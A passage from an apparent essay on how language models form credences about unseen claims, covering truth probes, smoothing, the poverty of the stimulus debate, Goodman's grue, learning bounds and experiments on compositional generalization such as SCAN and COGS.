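They then built a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither, and that searches all of a statement's tokens for the relevant signal instead of only the last one. It was more accurate and transferred better between cities, drugs and words. To test whether the models use what the probe detects, they shifted a model's activations in the direction the probe associated with truth, and compared the effect on the correct continuation with the effect on a random one. The difference was 0.439 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.155 for the simplest two-way probe. This partly meets Harding's condition that the model must use the information. But another two-way probe scored 0.411 even though it generalized poorly, so a probe can detect something that influences the model's output but isn't truth in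 general.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the directions for truth and falsehood are not opposites. On a scale from 1 (both on a single line) to 2 (perpendicular), their probe's directions scored 1.93. The method may explain some of this, because each direction had to separate one category from the other two. A distinct signal for the third category, invented names, would by itself keep the truth and falsehood directions from being exact opposites.

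Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label a statement "neither" if the model's knowledge gives too little support both to it and to its negation, which is different from the model being uncertain. With a threshold of 0.9, a credence of 0.8 that Lawton was older than Foch would count as "neither", although it contains useful information. The claim that a stranger's birthday is 3 May would count as false, since its negation has a probability of 364/365. In these cases a credence is more informative than three labels. "Neither" fits statements about Staakess better, but philosophers disagree even there. On Bertrand Russell's analysis, a statement about a city that does not exist is false, while P. F. Strawson would have said that it is neither true nor false. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked the models directly, some answered "false" too often, which may partly reflect a disagreement about logic.

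In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tested how invented statements affect 21 open models' judgments of real ones. In one experiment, they put 100 statements before a true claim, such as that Surat is in India, and asked the model whether the claim was true, false or neither. After statements about invented cities, the typical model stopped choosing "true" for about half of the city claims it had accepted before. After statements about places from fiction, like Bikini Bottom, the figure was 27%. For definitions of words, the figure was 49% or 67% with invented words, depending on how the researchers constructed them, and 34% with words from fiction. The claims that models gave up were often ambiguous or involved rare terms. One was that Lima is in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio.

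In the other experiment, Dies and colleagues retrained a probe with the invented statements labelled as true, and counted how many real truths it then stopped classing as true. The share was under 2% for cities, under 4% for medical claims and under 8% for definitions. These small numbers show that real truths remain easy to separate from falsehoods in the activations. Relabelling the probe's training examples changes nothing inside the model, so the results don't show whether its inner beliefs stay firm when a hundred strange statements precede a question and its answers waver. The large numbers are also ambiguous, because a switch from "true" to "neither" counted as giving up a claim. A model might make that switch because the preceding statements had changed how it interpreted the question.

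Invented names also test something different from unseen propositions. Lawton and Foch are both familiar, and only the comparison between them is new. A model might have a signal for unfamiliar names that works perfectly on Staakess but does not respond to Lawton and Foch. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented entities are a stand-in for what a model does not know, and suggest testing their probe on facts from after the model's training. Until someone does that, the most informative check on a model's credence in an unseen claim about familiar things is to ask about the claim in several ways and see whether the credence stays the same.

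## The poverty of the stimulus argument, for grammar and for truth

A model can assign a sensible credence to an unseen claim only if it assigns sensible probabilities to sentences it has never seen. The simplest kind of language model cannot do this because it estimates probabilities by counting, so every sentence missing from its corpus gets a probability of zero. Researchers call this the zero-frequency problem.

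Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, illustrates the problem of estimating an unseen sentence's probability from counts. His example corpus has three sentences: "i am from pittsburgh", "i study at a university" and "my mother is from utah". Half of the sentences that start with "i" continue with "am", so "am" gets a probability of 0.5 after "i". But no sentence starts with "i am from utah", so that sentence gets a probability of zero, as a random string of words would.

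The usual repair is to look back only a word or two. A bigram model estimates each word's probability from the single word before it, and every pair of words in "i am from utah" does occur in Neubig's corpus. Two of the three sentences start with "i", "am" follows "i" half the time, "from" always follows "am", and "utah" follows "from" half the time. The sentence therefore gets 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/6. Pairs that never occur need a further step called smoothing, which reserves a little probability for them. One simple version is

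P(word | previous word) = (1 − α) × (frequency after the previous word) + α × (overall frequency).

Neubig's corpus has 17 tokens, counting full stops. "Mother" appears once, but never after "a". With α set to 0.1, "mother" after "a" gets a probability of 0.1 × 1/17, or about 0.006, instead of zero.

The bigram model also gives exactly 1/6 to "i am from pittsburgh". If one person wrote all three sentences, the Pittsburgh sentence is true and the Utah sentence is false, yet the model gives them the same probability. Solving the zero-frequency problem makes it possible for a model to favour an unseen truth, but the model needs something else to do so.

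### Chomsky's sentence and Pereira's reply

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky used the zero-frequency problem to argue that statistics cannot explain grammar. He compared two nonsensical sentences, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously," which is grammatical, and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless," which is not. Presumably nobody had ever used either, so Chomsky concluded that any statistical model would have to reject both on the same grounds, although English speakers notice the difference at once.

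Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, replied that this holds only for models that give unseen events a probability of zero. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had a smoothing method in print by 1953, four years before Chomsky's book. Pereira's own model was a bigram model with 16 hidden word classes. It computes the probability of word *y* after word *x* as

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ_c p(*y* | *c*) p(*c* | *x*),

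where *c* runs over the classes. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a full table of word pairs has 100 million entries, while this model needs only about 320,000 numbers. It has to pool what it learns about similar words, and this lets it handle pairs it has never seen. *Aggregate and mixed-order Markov models for statistical language processing* lists the classes that emerged in a version with 32 of them. One contains "Friday", "Monday", "month" and "quarter", and another contains "billion", "hundred" and "million".

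After training on newspaper text, Pereira's model made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one. The ratio depends heavily on the model, and *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) gives one of only about 38 for a model based on runs of three words. Both ratios contradict Chomsky's claim about these two sentences, but neither provides a theory of grammar, since a grammatical sentence this odd may still be less probable than many ungrammatical ones.

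Hao (2025) argues in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* that such replies miss Chomsky's broader point. On Hao's reading, Chomsky was attacking theories of learning that don't explain how a learner generalizes from the sentences it has met to those it hasn't. Pereira's model does include an explanation, which is that words that appear in similar contexts behave alike. So the two sides agree that a learner needs some principle for going beyond its data, but disagree about what that principle has to be.

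### The argument premise by premise

Chomsky proposed that children are born with part of the principle. The poverty of the stimulus argument is the main argument for this view, and the usual example is how English speakers turn statements into yes/no questions.

A child encounters a finite number of sentences, including pairs like "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?", and gets hardly any explicit correction of bad grammar.

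Many rules fit such experience. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, list several, including moving the first auxiliary (a word like "is" or "can") to the front, moving the last one, and moving the one whose position in the sentence is a prime number. In "The dog is hungry", "is" is the first auxiliary, the last auxiliary and the third word, so all three rules give the right question. "The big dog is hungry" refutes the prime-number rule, because "is" is the fourth word, but it does not refute a rule that moves the auxiliary whose position is prime or 4. The correct rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The first-auxiliary rule is a more serious rival to it, because it fails only on sentences like "The man who is tall is happy", which it would turn into "Is the man who tall is happy?"

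Children reliably learn the correct rule, although they seldom hear the sentences that would distinguish it from its rivals. The argument's conclusion is that something in the learner must exclude the rivals. Pearl (2021) describes the general problem as an ambiguity in the data that the data alone cannot resolve.

In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Pullum and Scholz (2002) stated the argument more strictly to test it. In their version, infants learn a language either from data or with the help of innate priming. If they learn from data, they can never learn anything for which they lack crucial evidence. But they do learn such things, so they must have innate priming. Pullum and Scholz challenged the claim that the evidence is missing, and concluded that none of the four standard examples they examined holds up.

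Estimates of how much evidence children get differ widely, as King (2024) recounts in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*. Pullum and Scholz used back issues of the *Wall Street Journal* to estimate that a child hears about 7,500 relevant questions in three years, or seven a day. Critics objected that people don't talk to toddlers in the language of a financial newspaper. Geoffrey Sampson searched a broad collection of British English and estimated one relevant example every ten days, or about 110 in three years. Legate and Yang accept that some evidence exists but argue that there is too little. Chomsky and others later responded that the question rule was only a simple illustration, and that deeper properties of syntax are harder to learn.

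The step from "something in the learner" to "innate grammar" is also open to dispute. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner favour one generalization over another that fits its data equally well. Every learner needs one, and Chomsky's opponents never denied this. The philosopher W. V. Quine wrote that the behaviourist was "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate apparatus". Pereira accepts that a learner must restrict the range of models it considers, but sees no reason why the restriction should be specific to language. A general preference for less complex grammars might be enough. Hao suggests that we may not have to choose between learning from data and innate priming, because neural networks and children do both. Chesi (2024), a linguist in Chomsky's tradition, concedes in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* that the classic argument needs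 reworking.

### Learning grammar without the crucial sentences

Language models make part of this dispute testable, because an experimenter can control what the models read. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests for this purpose, called POSH-BENCH. They trained small models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of five. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. They then deleted the direct examples, the sentences that favour the correct rule over its rivals.

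The tests cover four constructions. The first is question formation, as in the example of the tall man. The second is islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of. English allows "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" The third is binding, which determines what words like "herself" can refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the word has to refer to the girl, so "himself" would be wrong. The fourth is the contraction of "want to" to "wanna", which English allows in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

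Each of the 4,500 test items pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. A model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives results for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and for a simpler model that uses only five words at a time. All the models learned from text that lacked the direct examples.

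| Construction | Transformer, 10m words | 30m | 50m | Five-word model, 50m | Children, younger → older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 61.4% | 67% → 78%; 55% → 93% (two types) |
| Question formation | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 56.9% | 38% → 80% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 57.6% | 65.1% | 43.1% | 58% → 89% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 70.1% | 84.9% | 74.6% | not given |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn something about all four constructions from indirect evidence, meaning data about related cases. The results for islands and binding support this best, because the transformer clearly beats the five-word model on both. The evidence from question formation is much weaker, because the transformer is barely above chance and doesn't improve with more text. The five-word model does slightly better than the transformer, even though it is very unlikely to represent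 main clauses. The "wanna" scores may also reflect which words tend to occur together. A transformer trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia, where "wanna" is very rare, scored 25.6%.

Restoring the direct examples made no consistent difference. They are rare, at about 0.2% of sentences for question formation and 0.07% for binding. On question formation, the models did slightly better without them, perhaps because the deleted sentences were complicated. At least for these learners, the shortage of direct examples was not the main obstacle.

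The children's figures come from older experiments in which children spoke or acted out sentences, so they aren't directly comparable with the models' scores, but the trends differ. Children go from 58% to 89% on binding between the ages of four and six, whereas the transformer reached 73% with 100 million words, which is more than a child hears by five. On question formation it scored 52% with the same amount of text. Far more text helps. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with the same design and 40 gigabytes of training text, scored 78.7% on question formation, and OpenAI's much later GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the test. A defender of the poverty of the stimulus argument can accept this, since the argument concerns what a learner can do with little input.

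If the transformers' biases are the wrong ones, adding better ones should help. Yang and colleagues tried training a model on nested brackets before any English, tying its attention to the grammatical tree of each sentence, and making it favour recent words early in training to imitate a child's limited memory. Tying attention to the tree helped most on general tests of grammar, and also with question formation and binding, but not with islands. The brackets and the recency bias together helped with islands, but none of these biases helped with everything.

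Other researchers have also deleted sentences from a corpus. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) removed every instance of a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from a corpus of a size a person might encounter. Models trained on the remaining text still gave the construction more probability than scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days". Further deletions suggested that the models had generalized from related phrases like "a few days". Patil and colleagues (2024) removed a wide range of constructions, one at a time, and found that models still did surprisingly well on most of them. These studies are good evidence that a model can learn a pattern without seeing an instance of it, but they mostly use adult text or constructions outside the classic debate.

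### Gaps that depend on other gaps

Evidence from harder constructions supports Chomsky's side. *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) responds to Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, who had argued that neural networks learn the rules for question words well enough to undermine the argument. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" leaves a gap after "with". Some gaps, which linguists call parasitic, are acceptable only if there is a second gap. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, if hard to read, but filling the second gap to give "annoy you soon" makes it ungrammatical. Across-the-board movement is similar but involves "and". "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but adding "you" after "annoy" makes it ungrammatical.

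Lan and colleagues tested seven models on thousands of such sentences, counting a success whenever a model gave the grammatical continuation even slightly more probability than the ungrammatical one. GPT-3, whose training text they equate to about 10,000 years of human experience, succeeded on 40.9% of the parasitic-gap sentences and 71.6% of the across-the-board sentences. The other models succeeded on at most 18.1% and 30.1%, so they usually favoured the ungrammatical continuation.

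That could be because "annoy you" is a common phrase. To allow for this, Lan and colleagues also used a more lenient test, which checks only whether "who" earlier in the sentence makes a gap more likely. Nearly all the models improved, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J, which had also been trained on an enormous amount of text, did convincingly well.

A failure like this might come from the model or from the corpus. To test this, Lan and colleagues added 200 simple examples to the Wikipedia text they had used to train one of the models, and retrained it. On the lenient test, its score rose from 56.7% to 97.2% for across-the-board movement and from 14.4% to 65.5% for parasitic gaps. On the original test, parasitic gaps improved only from 1.3% to 5.3%. The model could evidently learn much more than it had from the original text, which suggests that the text was too poor. Lan and colleagues call this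 conclusion tentative, because the corpus may contain other evidence that a better learner could use. They also retrained only one model, once. All seven models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they remain relevant to what a learner can extract from limited text.

Together with POSH-BENCH, these experiments make it hard to argue that direct examples are always necessary. But they don't show that a learner without a bias towards human grammar could do as well as a child given the same input.

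### From rules of grammar to truth values

A similar argument applies to truth. Suppose ten propositions are logically independent of one another and of everything a corpus states. The corpus is then consistent with all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of labelling them true or false. A model that labels such propositions correctly more often than chance must favour some labellings over others, and that preference does not come from logic alone.

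The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. If that date is a model's training cutoff, every emerald that the corpus correctly describes as green is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" fit those descriptions equally well, but they imply different colors for the first emerald that somebody digs up after the cutoff.

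More evidence of the same kind does not help. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data are

P(green | data) / P(grue | data) = [P(data | green) / P(data | grue)] × [P(green) / P(grue)].

Both hypotheses predict that every emerald examined so far is green, so the first factor on the right is 1. A learner that starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of green will still have odds of 99 to 1 after a million emeralds. If these are the only two hypotheses, its credence of 0.99 that the next emerald is green comes entirely from its bias.

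Goodman argued that whether "grue" is a more complicated idea than "green" depends on the language one starts with. "Bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, which sounds equally contrived. Goodman's solution was that people rightly rely on "green" because they have used it successfully in past predictions. He called such terms entrenched.

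Entrenchment may help to explain why language models don't make grue-like predictions about emeralds. Their training text contains many predictions and descriptions that use "green", and almost none outside philosophy that use "grue", so a model can inherit people's habits of generalization along with their vocabulary. But the model still needs a bias of its own to extend those habits to new cases. Kim and Kang (2026) argue formally in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* that no finite record implies a global assumption about the data, such as that all observations come independently from one unchanging source. A formal system can therefore include such an assumption only as an axiom. Their paper is about the probability of sentences, but the same gap between finite records and global assumptions exists for truth.

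Grue-like alternatives also occur in practice. Levinstein and Herrmann, for example, worried that a probe might detect the property "true or asserted in textbooks" instead of truth.

### How far the parallel holds

The premise that the input is finite carries over from grammar to truth, since no corpus states every true proposition. A language model is in one respect worse off than a child, because most of what a child hears is at least roughly grammatical, while a corpus mixes true and false statements and rarely labels them.

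The corpus leaves several answers open for supported claims and arbitrary facts, but it settles reworded and entailed claims. If a model gets a reworded or entailed claim wrong, it had enough evidence and failed to use it.

However, a model may have to learn the rules of inference from examples. Saul Kripke described a function, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Any finite list of correct sums also fits a function like this with a high enough threshold. A corpus that states the rules of addition determines what 48,271,936 + 70,615,208 is, but a network that learned from worked sums still needs a bias towards addition over quus-like functions. So the poverty of the stimulus argument can apply to how a model learns a method even when it doesn't apply to the claims that the method settles.

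The premise that learners reliably converge on the right answer is much weaker for truth than for grammar. Nearly every child masters the grammar of the surrounding language, but the model that El-Shangiti and colleagues tested on birth years did no better than guessing under the worst phrasing. Agreement with other people is also weaker evidence of being right about truth than about grammar. How English speakers talk determines what is grammatical in English, so a learner that matches them is right. But a model that matched the geologists of 1930 would have been wrong about continental drift.

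The greatest difference lies in what a bias could achieve. Grammar is a compact system in which a few rules cover an unlimited number of sentences, so a learner that favours the right sort of rule gains a great deal at once. Many facts follow no rule at all. A standard result in learning theory makes the contrast precise. Suppose a learner considers *H* possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks any that fits all its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate will be at most ε once the number of examples reaches

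*m* = (ln *H* + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose that each possible grammar can be written down in 10,000 bits, so that *H* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and set both δ and ε to 0.01. About 694,000 labelled examples are then enough, however many sentences the language contains. Now take a million unrelated yes-or-no facts. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, and the formula asks for about 69 million examples from a domain that has only a million. No cleverer method would help, because learning some of these facts reveals nothing about the others. (The result assumes that the examples and the test cases come independently from the same source, which is the kind of assumption Kim and Kang say no record can establish.)

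If every labelling of a set of propositions as true or false is equally likely, no bias does better than guessing. The best expected Brier score is then 0.25, which comes from assigning every proposition a credence of 0.5. A bias improves on that score only when some labellings are more likely than others and the bias gives more weight to roughly the same ones.

The parallel with grammar therefore holds for supported claims but not for arbitrary facts. The corpus leaves the answer open in both cases, but only supported claims have enough pattern for a bias to exploit, and only on them do models have a better-than-chance success that needs explaining.

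### Whether finite samples can teach truth

Some people doubt that a model can learn anything about truth in this way. Sergia, in *Can we apply formal theory analysis to the truth of LLM outputs?*, imagines a machine that prints the true statements of a simple formal system one by one, and an ideal learner that tries to continue the list. Sergia suspects that the share of true statements beginning with a certain symbol would keep rising and falling as the list grows, without settling, so a model would memorize the truths it had seen and fail on the rest. Sergia offers this as an intuition and asks for help with the mathematics.

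The intuition is wrong for the ideal learner. Sergia's learner uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that makes predictions using every computer program that might have produced the data, giving more weight to shorter ones. A machine that prints statements by applying axioms is a program, and Ray Solomonoff proved that his method's total error on any sequence produced by a program is finite. The learner would therefore eventually predict the list almost perfectly, even if the symbols' frequencies never stabilise.

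The worry is partly justified. Predicting the next statement on a list is easier than judging an arbitrary statement, and for arithmetic no program can judge every statement correctly. Nor can a real computer carry out Solomonoff induction. So there is no general method for learning all truths, but a model doesn't need one to have useful credences.

A regularity can support a credence even if it has exceptions. Suppose a corpus never says which of 100 small English towns lie on a river, and 70 of them do. A model with no information about any particular town can give each one 0.7 and get a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time. Now suppose that 40 of the towns have names ending in "-ford", which originally meant a river crossing, and that 38 of those are on rivers, compared with 32 of the other 60. Giving 0.95 to the first group and 0.53 to the second improves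 the score to about 0.17. Pereira describes how a learner can similarly hedge between whole models of its data by averaging their predictions, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far.

Even a partial regularity helps only if it extends from the cases people write about to the ones they don't. Writers may mention riverside towns more often because of their bridges and floods. If 90% of the towns in the corpus are on rivers but only 70 of the 100 unmentioned towns are, a model that carries the 90% figure over will assign each unmentioned town a probability of 0.9. Its Brier score on those towns will be 0.25, the same as if it had answered 0.5 every time.

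## Understanding a sentence never met before

Before a model can apply a pattern like the one about "-ford" names to a new sentence, it has to work out what the sentence claims. Suppose one of those small towns is called Millford. "Millford lies on a river" and "No river runs through Millford" are about the same town and the same feature, but the pattern supports the first sentence and counts against the second.

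A model can't look up the meaning of a sentence nobody has written, so it has to build the meaning from familiar words. A language is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how grammar combines them. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, give the precise version that the logician Richard Montague proposed in 1970. For every grammatical rule *F* that joins two expressions α and β, there must be a matching rule *G* that joins their meanings α′ and β′:

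if γ = *F*(α, β), then γ′ = *G*(α′, β′).

For example, grammar joins "brown" and "cow" into "brown cow". If the meaning of "brown" is the set of brown things and the meaning of "cow" is the set of cows, then *G* gives the set of things that belong to both. Idioms are exceptions, since knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean doesn't tell you what "kick the bucket" means.

Compositionality is associated with two abilities, systematicity and productivity. Systematicity means that anyone who understands a sentence such as "Dogs chase cats" also understands others built from the same parts, such as "Cats chase dogs". Productivity is the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences built from a finite vocabulary, such as "It's raining", "She knows that it's raining" and "He believes that she knows that it's raining".

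### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argue that neural networks lack these abilities unless somebody builds them in. They start from the observation that no English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "The girl loves John". Someone who had memorized a phrase book could easily know one sentence without the other. They hold that thought is systematic too, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

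They explain this by supposing that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. Each thought contains representations of John, the girl and loving, and each representation contributes the same meaning to both thoughts.

Their next premise is that neural networks have no such parts. A node may stand for "John loves the girl", but its connections only determine which other nodes it activates, so the network need not have a node for "The girl loves John". Adding nodes for features like "John as the one who acts" doesn't solve the problem. If John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active features are John and Bill as actors, Mary and Sally as the people acted on, loving, and hating. The same features would be active if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary.

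If minds were networks of this kind, we would expect arbitrary gaps in their abilities. A mind might infer "John went to the store" from a sentence saying that John and one other person went there, or John and three others, but not John and two others. Fodor and Pylyshyn say we never find such minds, and conclude that the mind is not a neural network at the level where psychologists describe thinking.

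Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could implement a symbol system. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this creates for networks as theories of the mind. A network that cannot explain systematicity fails as such a theory, while one that explains it by implementing a symbol system is not an alternative to symbols. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument wrongly assumes networks have no structured representations, and pointed to numerous attempts to build such representations. Other critics denied that people are as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn claim.

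Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a network's design doesn't guarantee systematicity, and they demand a mechanism that would reliably produce systematic networks. Training might be one, and researchers can test whether it is. Whether a successful network counts as an alternative to symbols or as a way of implementing them matters little for the question of how a model interprets an unseen claim.

### SCAN and COGS

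Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the first widely used test, SCAN, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network learns to translate commands into sequences of actions, so that "look opposite left twice" becomes "turn left, turn left, look, turn left, turn left, look". In one version, the training set contains "jump" only as a command on its own, while other verbs appear in many combinations. The network is then tested on commands like "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A person who learns a new verb can do this at once, but Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks of the time could not. In their later experiment, an ordinary transformer made no errors on new commands of the kinds it had practised but got 99% of the "jump" commands wrong.

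*COGS* (2020), by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, tests whether a network can translate sentences closer to ordinary English into logical formulas. Some of its tests put a familiar word in a new position. "Hedgehog" is always the subject in training, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but is the object in the test, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this kind of generalization as learning to fill fixed templates. Harder tests put a whole phrase in a new position. Training includes sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where the longer phrase is the object, and the test includes sentences like "The pizza in the oven burned", where it is the subject. Transformers did well on most of the word tests but got 0% on this phrase test.

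That zero exaggerates the failure. *ReCOGS* (2023) points out that COGS is supposed to test meaning but in practice tests whether a network can reproduce formulas in one notation. The notation numbers each thing by the position of its word in the sentence, so a network trained on COGS never has to combine a low number with a phrase like "in the oven". When the researchers added filler words like "um" and moved some phrases to the front of sentences, accuracy rose from 0% to 20.5%, even though these changes taught the network nothing about ovens or subjects. But the network still got nearly four fifths of the sentences wrong, so the notation can't explain the whole failure.

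### Practice at composing

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to teach systematicity directly. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a small transformer on 100,000 puzzles, each with its own invented language. In every puzzle, the network sees some example instructions with their meanings and has to work out the meaning of new instructions. Because the words change meaning from one puzzle to the next, memorizing their meanings does not help.

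Lake and Baroni tested the network on a language it had not seen, and gave the same puzzle to 25 people. "Dax" meant a red circle, "lug" meant a blue one, "fep" meant showing the previous circle three times, and "kiki" meant swapping what came before and after it. So "dax fep" meant three red circles, and "dax kiki lug" meant a blue circle followed by a red one. After studying 14 examples, people answered new instructions correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. The scores were close partly because the researchers had mixed typical human mistakes into the training at about the rate people made them. The best version of the network got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer.

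They then used a simpler form of the method on SCAN and COGS, shuffling the meanings of words during training. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Test | Ordinary transformer | With practice at composing |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" in new commands | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, words in new positions | 6.08% | 0.87% |
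| SCAN, longer sequences than in training | not given | 100% |
| COGS, new sentence structures | not given | 100% |

This result answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by showing that training can make a standard transformer systematic without added symbolic machinery. But the same kind of network failed without the practice, so Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that the design alone does not guarantee systematicity. The bottom two rows concern productivity, which this form of practice did not improve at all. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works only when a new puzzle resembles the ones the network practised on.

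### More data or more varied data

Language models normally learn from an enormous amount of text rather than from invented languages, so it matters whether the amount alone teaches them to compose or whether they need variety.

The cleanest test comes from image recognition. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tests networks trained to identify two attributes of an image, such as a digit and its colour, on combinations missing from the training set. In one experiment, each attribute had three values, and each value appeared with only one value of the other attribute during training. Even with four times as many training images, accuracy was 60 to 80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones.

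More images could not be enough on their own, because they might all fit the same shortcut. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, a network can identify every 3 in training by its colour. A red 7 would refute this shortcut, but another million red 3s would still fit it, much as another million green emeralds would fit "All emeralds are grue".

More varied combinations helped, but the networks needed many of them. When each value appeared with two of the three values of the other attribute, accuracy at recognizing digits still fell by about 78% on new combinations. Accuracy exceeded 90% on most of the datasets only when the networks had seen more than three quarters of all possible combinations. Natural data cover a much smaller share. Uselis and colleagues found that most adjective-noun pairings, such as "melted apple", were rare or absent even in a collection of 400 million captioned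 images.

The networks that did well had learned to represent a combination as roughly the sum of its parts. If the representations add up exactly, a network can calculate what it has never seen:

red 7 = red 3 + blue 7 − blue 3.

Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations for each value are enough for a model to get all the others right, provided the representations of the values are sufficiently independent of one another. With ten digits and ten colours, 20 combinations would be enough for all 100. The representations in large pretrained image models only partly had this structure.

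Moisio and colleagues found something similar in language. They reused the COGS test with the phrase "the pizza in the oven" and added new kinds of noun phrase to the training sentences, but never the kind of subject the test required. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Training sentences | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| Simple noun phrases, and phrases like "a cat on a mat" as objects only | 1.7% |
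| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives ("a big dog") | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| New verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

Increasing the original training set by 60% with more sentences of the same kinds made no difference (accuracy went from 2.1% to 1.7%). Adding new verb tenses, which vary the sentences but not their noun phrases, made little difference either. The overall trend is clear, but the individual steps are uncertain because accuracy varied widely between training runs. The last step may also be partly due to similarity, since the invented phrases put a new word between two nouns, where "on" or "in" would go.

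If a network has seen "on the plate" only in objects, the rule that such phrases belong only there fits its data. Examples of other phrases in both positions don't logically rule this out, but they make the general rule, that any noun phrase can go in either position, more plausible than a list of exceptions. In a further experiment, Moisio and colleagues generated 120 versions of SCAN, nearly all about the same size. With enough variety of the relevant kind, accuracy rose from 0–3% to 60–90%, whether the test used a new verb or a new structure. But when there were already many verbs, adding 90 new kinds of verb phrase lowered accuracy on the new verb from 93% to 76%, because each kind then had fewer examples.

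In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) report that larger networks and more data are enough for such generalization, provided the added data contains new combinations of the components that make up the tasks. They also found that training has to cover the possibilities well enough that no component is missing and no group of components appears only in isolation from the rest. Their networks were mostly much simpler than language models. The number of combinations these networks needed grew more slowly than the total number possible, which is encouraging because no corpus could contain every combination.

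Making a model larger does not make up for a lack of variety in its training text. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), small language models had to recall facts in new templates made of familiar parts. They failed when the training text had too little variety, and adding layers did not fix this. High variety helped only after long training. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), larger models generally did no better than smaller ones after further training on the task, and sometimes did worse. Larger models did do better when given examples in the prompt instead, but smaller models with further training still beat them.

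These experiments use small networks or old models, so they probably understate what current language models can do. Larger corpora are usually more varied. Moisio and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained language models had no trouble with subjects like "the pizza in the oven", presumably because such subjects are common in ordinary text. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) conclude that a gap remains between networks and people but is smaller than ever.

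### From truth conditions to a credence

Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. Most such novel text from language models is grammatical, but some of it is factually wrong. They take these errors as a sign that the models' productivity is less robust for meaning than for grammar. The errors don't show this, because a false sentence such as "Lawton was a goalkeeper" can have a clear meaning, and it is false because of that meaning.

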